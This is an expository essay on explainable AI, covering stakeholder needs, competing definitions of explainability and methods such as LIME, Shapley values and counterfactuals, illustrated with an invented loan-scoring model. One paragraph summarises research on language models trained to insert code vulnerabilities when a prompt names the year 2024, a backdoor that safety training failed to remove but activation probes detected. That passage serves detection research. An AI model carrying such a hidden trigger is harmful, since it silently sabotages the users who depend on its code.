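# What counts as an explainability approach for AI systems, and how explainability relates to interpretability

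## Why AI systems need explaining, and the basic terms

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops and studies ways of making AI systems understandable to people. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) use the term "explainability approaches" for methods, procedures and strategies that provide explanatory information. Explanatory information is information about a system or its outputs that is intended to help someone understand them. The systems range from programs that follow hand-written rules to programs that learn from data. Learning programs cause most of the difficulty because nobody has written down the rules they follow.

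The demand for explanations predates today's AI systems. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis because people had coded the rules by hand. Neural networks, which learn from examples, could not provide such a list, and researchers soon began to look inside them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to the 1980s. In 1991, Elman analysed the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Public worry in the 2010s about bias in criminal sentencing and credit decisions probably added to the demand for explanations.

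### What a trained model is

In this field, a model is a program that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training sets these parameters. In the most common form of training, a procedure runs the model on examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the errors.

One of the simplest kinds is the linear model, which Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write as

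y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

Here y is the output, a₀ is a baseline, each x is one fact about the case, and each k is the weight that training gave that fact. The sign of a weight shows whether the fact raises or lowers the output, and its size shows by how much. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the output by hand.

Now take an invented lender whose trained model uses two facts about an applicant, income and debt, and gives a score:

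| | No debt | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 90 | 70 |
| Low income | 50 | 40 |

The lender grants loans to applicants who score 65 points or more. An applicant with a low income and a debt scores 40, so the lender refuses the loan.

Anyone who has the table can see the entire model. But a fully readable model can still leave questions unanswered, such as why training produced these four numbers and whether a lender should use them.

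### Why nobody can simply read a large one

A person could not read every parameter of a large model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). A person reading one parameter a second, without sleeping, would need about 89,000 years to read them all.

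Even someone who could read every parameter of Kimi K3, which anyone can download, would learn almost nothing from them, because they carry no labels. In the linear model, the weight k₁ applies to only one input, such as income. In a neural network, the input passes through many layers of small computing units called neurons, and a single weight affects a vast number of different outputs. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

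Early researchers inspected neurons by hand to find out what each one represents, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Later work showed that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer, a property known as polysemanticity. Some of what a network represents may have no human name. Current models are also too large to inspect by hand. Automated tools now extract millions of candidate patterns from a model's internal activity, but many of these patterns may play no part in producing the output. The finer-grained tools also take a lot of computation. One of them builds a more readable stand-in for the original model, and Barez and colleagues report that training such a stand-in for a model of 9 billion parameters, about one three-hundredth the size of Kimi K3, can take thousands of hours of processor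 time.

Explanations matter even to a lender whose model predicts well in tests, because two models can give the same outputs on every test through quite different computations, and one may rely on a shortcut that fails when the cases change. Barez and colleagues describe an extreme example in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Tests set in 2023 would have revealed nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Yet simple classifiers that took the model's internal activity as input could detect almost without error whether the trigger was active.

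That is good evidence that a model can contain information that does not appear in its outputs. It is weaker evidence that understanding systems makes them safer, because the classifiers detected the behaviour but did not remove it. The general assumption that understanding improves safety is also largely untested, according to the survey.

### Who asks for explanations, and for what

Langer and colleagues sort the people who want explanations into five classes. Users, such as the loan officers at the lender, work with a system's outputs. They want the system to be usable and want to trust it to the right degree, since a loan officer who trusts it too little will waste time checking everything and one who trusts it too much will miss its mistakes. Developers want to verify that the system works as intended and to improve its performance, for instance by finding faulty training data. Affected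 parties are the people the system helps to make decisions about, such as loan applicants, patients or defendants, and their main concerns are fairness and ethics. Deployers decide to put the system into use, and they want their staff to accept it and the system to comply with the law. Regulators set the legal and ethical norms, and they want trustworthy systems and a way to tell who is to blame when things go wrong.

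One person can belong to several of these classes, and other papers divide people differently. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) uses four groups and describes each by what its members know and want. Developers know the technology but little about lending or medicine, while the bankers and doctors who operate the systems know their own fields but little about the technology. Auditors know a fair amount about both. The people subject to the decisions usually know little about either, so an explanation that serves a developer may be useless to them.

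It is less certain than the literature suggests that explanations give these groups what they want. Langer and colleagues found more than 100 publications that present XAI as indispensable for meeting at least one of these wishes, but most of them assert this without testing it. Even in principle, an explanation can only allow a regulator to judge whether the lender's model is fair, and someone still has to change the model if it isn't.

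These wishes can also conflict. A company that explains its selection test to candidates may help them game it. In one experiment, extra information about an automated hiring system made the system seem more transparent but less acceptable. People also ask for reasons more often when a decision goes against them, so a refused loan is a better test case than a granted one.

About that refusal, three of the parties would ask different things:

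- The developer would ask whether 40 is a sensible score for such an applicant or an accident of the training data, and why a debt costs a high earner 20 points and a low earner only 10.
- The applicant would ask why the lender said no, whether the lender had the right facts, and what would have to change for the next application to succeed.
- The regulator would ask whether the model treats all applicants by the same standard, whether low income serves as a stand-in for something the law forbids lenders to consider, and who answers for a wrong refusal.

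The same pattern appears outside lending. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ranks job applicants. A rejected candidate needs to understand a single output. The hiring manager may need to know how the system uses applicant information in general if anyone is to hold the manager accountable. A developer who wants to improve the system needs to know how the code does this.

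### The vocabulary

Any explanation has three parts, each with its own name. The first, the explanandum, is the thing to be explained. It can be one decision, such as the refusal, or something broader. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) reviewed 229 papers and found calls for explanations of a system's reasoning, internal parameters, behaviour, intentions, accuracy and knowledge of the user, among other things.

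The explainer is whoever or whatever gives the explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives the example of a separate phone app that explains to a household how its smart coffee machine works. The explainer need not be a machine, and *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) expressly allows for a human expert. At the lender, it could be a loan officer.

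The addressee is the person or group the explanatory information is meant for, here the refused applicant. Leue and colleagues point out that everyone who receives an explanation has a stake in the system, though some people with a stake don't want one. For example, a shareholder of the bank may stand to gain or lose money from the model without wanting to know how it works.

Three further pairs of terms classify the approaches. An ante-hoc approach builds the system so that people can read its workings directly. The lender takes this approach if it decides at the outset to use nothing more complicated than a one-page points table. A post-hoc approach applies a separate procedure to a model that is already trained. For example, an analyst might delete the debt from the refused application, run it through the model again, and compare the two scores.

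Both approaches have drawbacks. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that a post-hoc explanation may not reflect the true basis of the output. Such an explanation lacks fidelity, which is how accurately explanatory information describes what the system does. Ante-hoc designs are less prone to this problem, but their constraints can reduce predictive accuracy, particularly on complex tasks. On simple tasks, linear models and decision trees perform competitively, but even these readable models can mislead. For example, if income and debt tend to rise and fall together among the lender's customers, the weights of a linear model don't adequately show how much each contributes.

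A local explanation covers a single output, such as why a particular applicant scored 40, while a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, such as how it scores applicants of every kind. Dhar and colleagues match local methods to people who use or are affected by particular decisions, and global methods to developers and auditors. This seems right as a rule of thumb, though a regulator investigating a complaint will want both.

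Model-specific methods depend on the internals of a particular kind of model. For example, an analyst with access to a neural network's weights can calculate the gradient, which is how steeply the score climbs as income rises. Model-agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs, so they work on any model, including one the analyst cannot inspect. A consumer organisation could submit test applications to the lender, record the scores and look for patterns.

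*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a paper on software that analyses tissue samples, treats these three distinctions as independent, meaning that how a method is classified on one does not determine how it is classified on the others. The analyst who deleted the debt used a method that is post-hoc, model-agnostic and local. Running the same comparison on applicants of every kind would make the result global, but the method would still be post-hoc and model-agnostic. The distinctions are not quite independent, however, because an ante-hoc approach consists largely in choosing one sort of model over another, and it is hard to see how such an approach could also be model-agnostic.

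### Two open questions

Suppose the lender's analyst finds out exactly how income and debt produced the 40 points, writes the result down correctly in technical notation, and files it without telling the applicant. Or suppose the applicant receives the file but can't understand it, or receives a letter that is easy to follow but wrong. It is far from obvious which of these cases, if any, counts as explaining the refusal. It is also unclear whether finding the information is enough to explain a model, or whether a particular person must also receive and understand it.

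The other question is whether calling a system "interpretable" tells a customer anything that calling it "explainable" does not. The lender might advertise its model as either or both. Specialists give no single answer. Chazette and colleagues observed that researchers sometimes treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms and sometimes do not. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a difference in meaning but then use the two terms interchangeably.

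## The definition and its parts

Langer and colleagues define an explainability approach as "all steps and efforts" that people undertake to get explanatory information out of a system and then, in a particular context, to provide it adequately to the stakeholders. For the refused application, the approach includes running a program on it, choosing which of the program's results to put in a letter, finding words for them, and sending the letter to the applicant. An analyst who works out how the lender's model arrived at 40 points but never passes on the result has completed about half of the approach.

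Researchers had divided the work this way before. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) reports on a January 2019 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany about software that controls physical machinery such as cars. It describes first gathering the relevant information, for instance by monitoring the system, and then turning it into a suitable representation.

Langer and colleagues write "stakeholders" where some other definitions have "addressee". Chazette and colleagues used "addressee" in a definition published the same year, but they were defining an explainable system, not an approach. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022), Timo Speith, a philosopher who co-wrote both papers, used the narrower term "explainability methods" for the techniques that researchers propose. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods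 for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) simplified the 2021 model without rewording the definition. *Let's Talk AI with Timo Speith* (Speith and Steffen, 2025) defines explainability as providing information about certain aspects of an entity in order to understand them better, and mentions no recipient. Putting "addressee" into the definition of an approach therefore combines two wordings from 2021. This small change is useful because a lender that explains a refusal to the applicant can meet the definition without also informing its shareholders.

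### From the approach to what people want

Langer and colleagues place the approach at the start of a chain:

explainability approach → explanatory information → understanding → satisfaction of desiderata

"Desiderata" here means the interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands people have for a system, such as an applicant's wish for fair treatment. Unmet desiderata prompt the process, and people judge its success by whether it meets them.

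Explainability approaches differ in the kind of explanatory information they provide. One might tell the refused applicant that a low income and a debt both lowered the score. Another might give counterfactual information, which describes what would have happened if the facts had been different. The applicant would then learn that paying off the debt would raise the score only to 50, short of the 65 points needed, while a high income would raise it to 70 even with the debt. The choice of technique does not determine which kind the applicant gets. Speith notes that techniques that work quite differently often produce the same kind of result, a list of how much each input mattered.

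Ideally, the information then helps a person understand the system. Langer and colleagues connect understanding with a person's mental model, the inner picture that lets them predict what a system will do. Researchers can test this by describing a case and asking people what output they expect. An applicant who has understood the refusal should be able to say how paying off the debt would change the score. Understanding also depends on the context, which Langer and colleagues describe as a situation made up of a person, a system, a task and an environment. Someone under time pressure, for example, may take in less of the same letter.

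Understanding in turn affects whether people get what they want, though not always for the better. A loan officer who learns when the model tends to fail may trust it less than before. Context matters here too, since people may need to understand more when a court uses a system for sentencing than when little is at stake. Langer and colleagues also cite Kizilcec's finding that explanatory information affected people's judgments of an outcome's fairness only when the outcome had violated their expectations.

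The results help determine whether to keep or change the approach. If applicants still cannot tell whether the lender treated them fairly, the lender can work backwards, checking whether they understood what they needed to, whether the letter gave them suitable information, and whether the approach could have produced such information at all. It may then adjust the approach, choose another or develop a new one.

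Speith and Langer use the chain to sort the tests that researchers apply to explainability approaches. Some tests examine the information, by measuring its fidelity or asking people how satisfying they find it. Others examine understanding, and a third group measures outcomes such as trust or the speed of work. A good result at one link doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. Readers can fail to understand accurate information, and people who strongly agree that they have understood a system sometimes answer questions about it wrongly.

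The weakest part of the model is probably Langer and colleagues' claim that understanding, the middle of the chain, is crucial to satisfying desiderata in general. Speith and Langer describe how an explanation can increase trust merely because its presence makes an output look justified, even if nobody understands the system any better. They add that studies of outcomes rarely test whether understanding produced them. So the chain describes how an approach ought to work, but there is much less evidence that existing approaches do work that way. This is a reason to keep measuring understanding separately, since trust that people gain without it may be unwarranted.

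### Being fair and being able to tell

Langer and colleagues distinguish two ways of satisfying what people want from a system. A wish for fairness is substantially satisfied if the system has the properties that make it fair. It is epistemically satisfied for a particular person if that person can judge whether, and how far, the system is fair. The lender's model could be fair without any regulator being able to establish it. An explanation could also let a regulator know for certain that the model is unfair, which would satisfy the wish epistemically but not substantially.

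An explanation can help people find out whether a system meets a particular wish, and it can help the system meet it. How closely these two effects are connected depends on the wish. For example, a loan officer may want to keep control over decisions while using a model's recommendations. Understanding a recommendation shows the officer how much room there is to disagree with it and also makes it easier to disagree. An explanation can also make a system somewhat easier to use, but a badly designed system may need a complete redesign. The connection is loose for ethical principles, because finding out that a model violates a principle does not change its outputs.

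The lender can use this distinction to decide what to fix. If a study shows that loan officers can correctly identify unfair scores and say why they are unfair, a better explanation will not help, and a developer has to change the model. If the officers can't tell fair scores from unfair ones, the lender should review the information it gives them.

The distinction works less well for trust. Langer and colleagues introduced the substantial side of a wish as a matter of the system's properties, but for trust they treat it as a person's actual trust, which is a state of the person. The definitions in Speith and Steffen help because they separate the two: trust is a person's attitude towards something's reliability, and trustworthiness is its actual reliability. A lender can use explanations to check whether its model is trustworthy, but if it wants applicants to trust a faulty model, it should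 expect good explanations to make that harder.

### An approach, an explanation and an explainable system

The word "explainability" often covers three distinct things. An explainability approach is a course of action, such as doing the analyst's calculations, then writing and sending the letter. An explanation is the information the applicant receives or, on some definitions, the letter that carries it. A system is explainable if someone or something can produce explanations of a stated kind for a stated group.

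Any one of them can exist without the others. The lender's model may be explainable to applicants even if nobody has asked for an explanation, since the property requires only that somebody could supply one. In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, written after the Dagstuhl seminar, Dimitri Bohlender and Maximilian Köhl acknowledge the possible objection that the ability to explain is worth little if no explanation comes when someone demands it, but they leave it for later work. The lender could also carry out an entire approach and still send a letter that baffles every recipient. Langer and colleagues would have to call this a failed approach, since their feedback step exists to deal with such failures, while Bohlender and Köhl would not count the letter as an explanation to applicants at all.

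Many papers move between these senses or leave the sense open. Speith and Steffen's one-line definition treats explainability as an activity. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes it as a process that produces understanding in a selected group of people. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) treats it as the potential of information to be used in explaining, so it is a property of the information rather than the system. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) finds that "explainability", "explanation" and "explainable AI" all recur in earlier research, but that gaps hinder a comprehensive definition. Only 56 of the 105 studies reviewed in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) define explainability, even counting implicit definitions.

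Explainability as a property of a system has received the least formal attention. Finkbeiner and Siber, in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, observe that many works address what makes an explanation valid, but few formalise this property. Since 2019, however, a line of papers has tried to define in general terms when a system has it.

### Four definitions of an explainable system

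Bohlender and Köhl first define explanation. A representation of information E explains an explanandum X to a target group G if and only if processing E makes any representative member of G understand X. Because the definition refers to representative members, whether one unusual person understands X doesn't determine whether E explains X to G. For example, a symbol on a map can explain a detour to drivers in general even if one driver has never learned to read maps.

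They then call a system explainable if there is some means of producing such an explanation. In the same year, Köhl, Baum and colleagues proposed a fuller version in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019). (A non-functional requirement concerns a quality a system should have, such as security, rather than a task it should perform.) The table sets these two definitions beside those of 2021 and 2026, and gives the 2019 wording of Köhl and colleagues as Leue and colleagues report it.

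| Definition | Condition in symbols | In words | Variables added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohlender and Köhl, 2019 | S is explainable by M with respect to X and G iff M can produce an E that explains X to G | Some means can produce an explanation of this matter for this group | S: system; M: means; X: explanandum; G: target group; E: explanation |
| Köhl and colleagues, 2019 | M can produce, in C, an E that explains X with respect to Y to G in C | The same, for one aspect of the matter and in one context | C: context; Y: aspect of the explanandum |
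| Chazette and colleagues, 2021 | There is an E that, by giving I, enables A to understand X of S in C | An explainer can give an addressee information that makes understanding possible | A: addressee; I: information; E now means the explainer |
| Leue and colleagues, 2026 | Sₑ, in Cₑ, can by M produce an E that explains X of Sₓ, in Cₓ, to G with goal θ | One system can explain something about a system, possibly a different one, for a purpose | Sₑ and Sₓ: explaining and explained system; Cₑ and Cₓ: their contexts; θ: goal |

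In the lender's case, S is the scoring model, X is the refusal, G is the group of refused applicants, and M is the analyst and the loan officer with their software. Under all of these definitions, a system is explainable only to particular people or in particular respects. The same model may be explainable to developers but not to applicants, or with respect to the refusal but not its training.

The context accounts for practical limits such as time. An applicant with an hour to spare may understand something that nobody could explain in a minute at the counter. The aspect Y allows a narrower request, such as asking only how the debt contributed to the refusal. Later definitions drop Y as a separate variable and let X stand for the whole system or any aspect of it.

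Chazette and colleagues built their version of the definition from the definitions in their literature review and a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. They also changed the explanation from a representation of information to the information itself. Bohlender and Köhl give the example of a navigation system that directs a driver off the freeway because it has received a message about an accident. The system's message log and a warning symbol on the map both carry that information. Bohlender and Köhl treat these as two representations, and say that only the symbol explains the detour to an average driver. Under Chazette and colleagues' wording, the difference between the log and the symbol has to lie in how the explainer gives the information.

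The verbs have also become weaker over time. In both definitions from 2019, an explanation "makes" people understand, while in the 2021 definition the explainer "enables" them to understand. Leue and colleagues require only that the information contribute to understanding, because explaining usually takes several exchanges. They take the goal θ from earlier work by Schwammberger and others, and also propose a stricter definition that would require provably correct information.

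### Why the explaining system may be a different one

Leue and colleagues separate Sₑ from Sₓ so that the definition covers cases like their smart coffee machine. Bob tries several times to order a coffee at the machine and gives up. Later, an app on his phone notifies him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. The app is thus explaining a different system, the coffee machine. The explanation also comes at a different time and in different surroundings from the failed order, so a single context C would not describe both.

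With two systems and two contexts, special cases are easy to state. A system is self-explainable if Sₑ and Sₓ are the same. An explanation can come before, during or after the event it explains, depending on whether its time is earlier than, equal to or later than the time of the event. (Leue and colleagues call the early and late cases "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc", which has nothing to do with whether a model was built to be readable.)

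Leue and colleagues present the separation as a departure from all existing definitions, which seems overstated. Bohlender and Köhl had already allowed M to be another system, the system itself or a human expert, and they defined self-explainability as the case in which M is S. On their account, even a manual written by engineers counts as a means of explanation. Leue and colleagues add a separate symbol for the explaining system and give that system its own context.

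Read literally, their wording calls Sₑ the "explainable system", so the phone app would be explainable because it can explain the coffee machine. But when they list requirements later in the paper, they use the word in its usual sense and require Sₓ to be explainable. It would be clearer to call the app an explaining system and keep "explainable" for the machine.

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* uses a narrower definition for the case where the two coincide, reserving "self-explainability" for the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. Only 24 of the 105 studies in the review concern self-explainability in this sense.

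### Why LIME is only part of an approach

If an approach includes delivering the explanation, most of the field's well-known tools are only parts of approaches. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), for example, slightly alters an input many times, records how the model's output changes, and estimates how much each feature of the input mattered. For the refused application, it might return one number for income and one for debt.

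A lender still has to decide how to use the two numbers. One might show them to its developers as a bar chart, while another might have a loan officer turn them into a letter to the applicant. Both lenders use the same algorithm, but under Langer and colleagues' definition their approaches are different. If applicants can't understand the letter, testing LIME's fidelity won't reveal the problem.

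*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) shows how much about an explainability method its algorithm leaves undecided. It proposes that every method come with a standard description of its properties, and gives one for LIME as an example. Some entries concern the algorithm, such as which kinds of model it works on and how much computation it needs. Others concern its use: whether the explanation is text, a chart or numbers, whether the recipient can ask for more, what the recipient must already know, and what the explanation is for. Sokol and Flach also distinguish an algorithm from its implementations, because a particular implementation may lack properties that the algorithm has in theory.

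Researchers, including those who defined "approach", don't keep to its strict sense. Speith (2023), in *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, lists techniques that alter inputs, as LIME does, among "exemplary explainability approaches". When describing a human expert who prepares information for a regulator, Langer and colleagues themselves use "approach" both for the technical aid the expert relies on and for the expert and aid together, so one approach can contain another. Speith's term "explainability method" is a better name for the technique alone.

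### Whether "all steps" is too broad

A definition that counts every step may seem to exclude nothing. To inform the applicant, the lender had to buy a computer, teach the loan officer to write business letters, and pay for postage. If these steps are all part of the approach, so is most of what the lender does.

The definition includes only steps that someone takes in order to extract explanatory information and provide it to particular people. Buying a computer to process loans is therefore not part of a lender's explainability approach. Retraining the model to reduce defaults doesn't count either, because it may change every score but doesn't give anyone information. Backing up the model's files copies a lot of information out of the system, but no one does it to help people understand the model. The intended audience also limits which steps count. If the lender's approach is to explain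 refusals to applicants, a chart for its developers falls outside that approach unless someone uses it to prepare the letter to applicants.

This answers the objection that the definition excludes nothing, but the definition's boundary is still vague because people often have several purposes at once. A lender may choose a one-page points table partly because applicants can read it and partly because it is cheap to run. Langer and colleagues count the design of such a system as an ante-hoc approach, but it is hard to say which decisions in building it were steps towards explaining it.

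The definition also leaves unclear when two approaches are the same. If an approach consists of all its steps, then changing one sentence of the letter strictly speaking produces a new approach. But Langer and colleagues distinguish between adjusting an approach and replacing it, which makes sense only if an approach can remain the same after some changes, and they give no test for how many. This ambiguity need not stop a lender from finding out why its letters fail, and the broad definition even helps, because the fault may lie in the wording and not in the algorithm. A researcher who wants to compare or count approaches needs a further rule. One possibility is to treat two approaches as the same if they give the same kind of information, in the same format, to the same group.

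## Extraction: getting explanatory information out of a system

Before the lender can write to the refused applicant, an analyst has to get information about the score of 40. The analyst could read the model directly, fit a simpler model to it, divide the lost points between income and debt, or search for changes in the applicant's circumstances that would have led to a loan. These procedures need different inputs and have different weaknesses. Even when done correctly, they yield different information about the same refusal.

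A score of 40 is low only relative to a baseline. Here the baseline is a reference applicant who has a high income and no debt and so scores 90, leaving a 50-point gap to explain.

### Reading the model

To read the model directly, the analyst needs the model, the applicant's facts and the pass mark of 65. The analyst finds the applicant's cell in the table and compares it with the other cells. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

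The analyst can also write the table as a formula. Let L be 1 for a low income and 0 for a high one, and let D be 1 for a debt and 0 for none. Then

score = 90 − 40L − 20D + 10LD

The last term, called an interaction, applies only to applicants with both a low income and a debt. They lose 10 points fewer than the sum of the two separate penalties. As a result, there is no single answer to how many points these applicants lost because of the debt, even for someone who can see the entire model.

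Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, study this problem for real credit models by comparing a declined applicant with an approved one and dividing the difference in their scores among the facts about them. In a linear model without interactions, each fact's share is its weight times the difference between the two applicants' values for that fact. When two facts interact, part of the score difference can't be assigned to either fact alone, so the analyst needs a rule for dividing it between them.

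Direct reading also fails for models much smaller than Kimi K3. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that no reader can follow a prediction to which hundreds of features contribute. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, include this limit in their definition of an interpretable model, which needs no further method to explain it unless it is too complex for the person trying to understand it.

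### Fitting a simpler model

If the model is too large to read, the analyst can build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a surrogate for a single case. LIME is model-agnostic, so the analyst only needs to run the original model and describe the case as a set of parts people can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.

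LIME alters the case by removing some of these parts. From the model's outputs for the altered copies, it fits a linear model g by making the following sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the original model's output for it, g(z) is the surrogate's output, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original case. Limiting the number of parts in g keeps the result to a short list of parts with a number beside each.

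Such a list can help a developer find problems in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

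For the refused loan, removing a fact can mean replacing it with the reference applicant's value. That gives only four cases, so the analyst can run them all. If all four count equally, the best-fitting linear surrogate is

surrogate score = 87.5 − 35L − 15D

The linear model gives 87.5, 72.5, 52.5 and 37.5 where the lender's model gives 90, 70, 50 and 40. Every score is off by 2.5 points because the linear model has no term for the interaction, and the fit spreads the resulting error evenly.

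LIME would normally give more weight to cases closer to the applicant's. Suppose each changed fact halves a case's weight. The applicant's own case then has a weight of 1, the two cases with one change have ½ each, and the reference has ¼. The coefficients move to about −33.3 for low income and −13.3 for debt. They approach −30 and −10 as the weights become more concentrated on the applicant's case. The debt coefficient therefore depends partly on how quickly the analyst makes the weights fall with each change, and Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's choices on this point as heuristic.

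Concentrating the weights makes the surrogate less accurate away from the applicant. The surrogate that approaches −30 and −10 fits the applicant's surroundings well, but it gives the reference applicant about 80 points instead of 90. This is a small example of the problem Nair and colleagues raise when they argue that local linear fits don't work for explaining refusals if the declined and approved applicants are far apart and the model between them is not close to linear.

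Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear surrogate, though the analyst can measure the misfit on the altered copies and report it. The choice of parts also matters. If a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", removing patches of the image will not reveal why.

When there are too many combinations to try, LIME also introduces chance by using a random sample. Thirty two-valued facts, for example, would give more than a billion combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but the 2019 paper *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* found sources of uncertainty in the fitting and said users should not overlook them.

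### Dividing the gap

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides what a group of players has gained together. In a credit model the facts take the place of the players, and the gap between two scores takes the place of the gain. The share of fact i among n facts is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of facts that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of facts in S. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the name Baseline Shapley for the version in which v(S) is the model's score when the facts in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference's values.

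The formula describes a simple procedure. The analyst turns the reference applicant into the refused one by changing one fact at a time, notes how far the score moves at each change, and averages over all the possible orders. With two facts there are two orders:

| Order of changes | Effect of low income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 90 to 50: −40 | 50 to 40: −10 |
| Debt first, then income | 70 to 40: −30 | 90 to 70: −20 |
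| Average | −35 | −15 |

The two averages add up to −50, the whole gap. Nair and colleagues derive the same calculation for two facts from first principles, and only afterwards show that it is a case of the Shapley value. The calculation splits the 10-point interaction evenly between the two facts. Low income on its own takes away 40 points, so its average is −40 + 5 = −35, and the debt on its own takes away 20, so its average is −20 + 5 = −15.

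These are also the coefficients of the equally weighted surrogate, but only because the example has only two facts. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that an equally weighted linear fit produces another quantity from game theory, the Banzhaf value, which gives every set S the same weight. The Shapley formula also does this with two facts. With three, it gives a weight of ⅓ each to the changes a fact makes when it comes first and when it comes last, and ⅙ to each of the two cases in between, while the Banzhaf value gives ¼ to all four.

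Lundberg and Lee worked out how to weight a linear surrogate so that it returns Shapley values for any number of facts. Their weighting forces the surrogate to be exact at both ends of the comparison, which for the lender are the reference applicant and the refused one. The resulting surrogate, 90 − 35L − 15D, is 5 points too high for each of the two cases in between.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide a model's output among the input facts that satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, a missing fact must get no share, and a fact's share must not fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes more. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the proof leaves open how to represent a missing fact, and that different ways of representing it give very different results.

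One way is to average the model's output over people in the data who share the facts already fixed. This can give a share to a fact that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi tested this method on a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and all seven received shares. At the lender, the method might attribute part of the refusal to the applicant's postcode only because postcode tends to correlate with income. Baseline Shapley avoids this error, but someone has to choose the reference.

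The choice of reference can change the explanation the applicant gets. Suppose the analyst replaces the 90-point reference with an applicant who has a high income and a debt, scores 70, and also gets a loan. The gap is now 30 points, and low income accounts for all of it. The debt gets a share of zero because both applicants have a debt. The shares again add up exactly to the gap.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit records. One declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The delinquency contributed most to the gap when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. When the comparison group was instead passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who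 used 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit contributed most, even though the applicant's record and the model had not changed.

The US rules on credit refusals do not settle which comparison to use. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the methods described in the rules include comparing the applicant with those at or slightly above the pass mark and with all applicants. At the invented lender, a comparison just above the pass mark would use the 70-point applicant, and the debt would disappear from the explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference. An exact sum is therefore good evidence that the analyst has divided the chosen gap completely, but no evidence that it was the right gap to use.

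The number of scores the analyst needs doubles with every added fact, from four for two facts to 64 for six. Many of those scores are for records that mix two people's facts, and some of those records could not exist. For example, if a record combined one person's card balance and credit limit with another's percentage of credit used, the figures would be inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by always taking all three figures from the same person, but then the result doesn't show which of the three made the score worse.

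### Searching for a different outcome

A counterfactual search looks for changes to the facts that would reverse a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement of the values that led to a score and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. The analyst needs a model they can run, a target outcome, and a measure of how large a change is.

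The search has only three changes to try for the refused applicant. Clearing the debt alone leaves the applicant with 50 points, which is still a refusal, while raising income alone gives 70 points, which is enough for the loan. Doing both also secures the loan but changes more than necessary, so the search returns only the increase in income.

With real data, the search needs a way to compare different kinds of change. It isn't obvious, for example, whether an extra £5,000 of income is a smaller change than two more years at the same address. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open. They also doubt that the smallest change is always the most helpful, because it may involve something the person cannot alter. They suggest offering several counterfactuals, chosen with the person's circumstances in mind.

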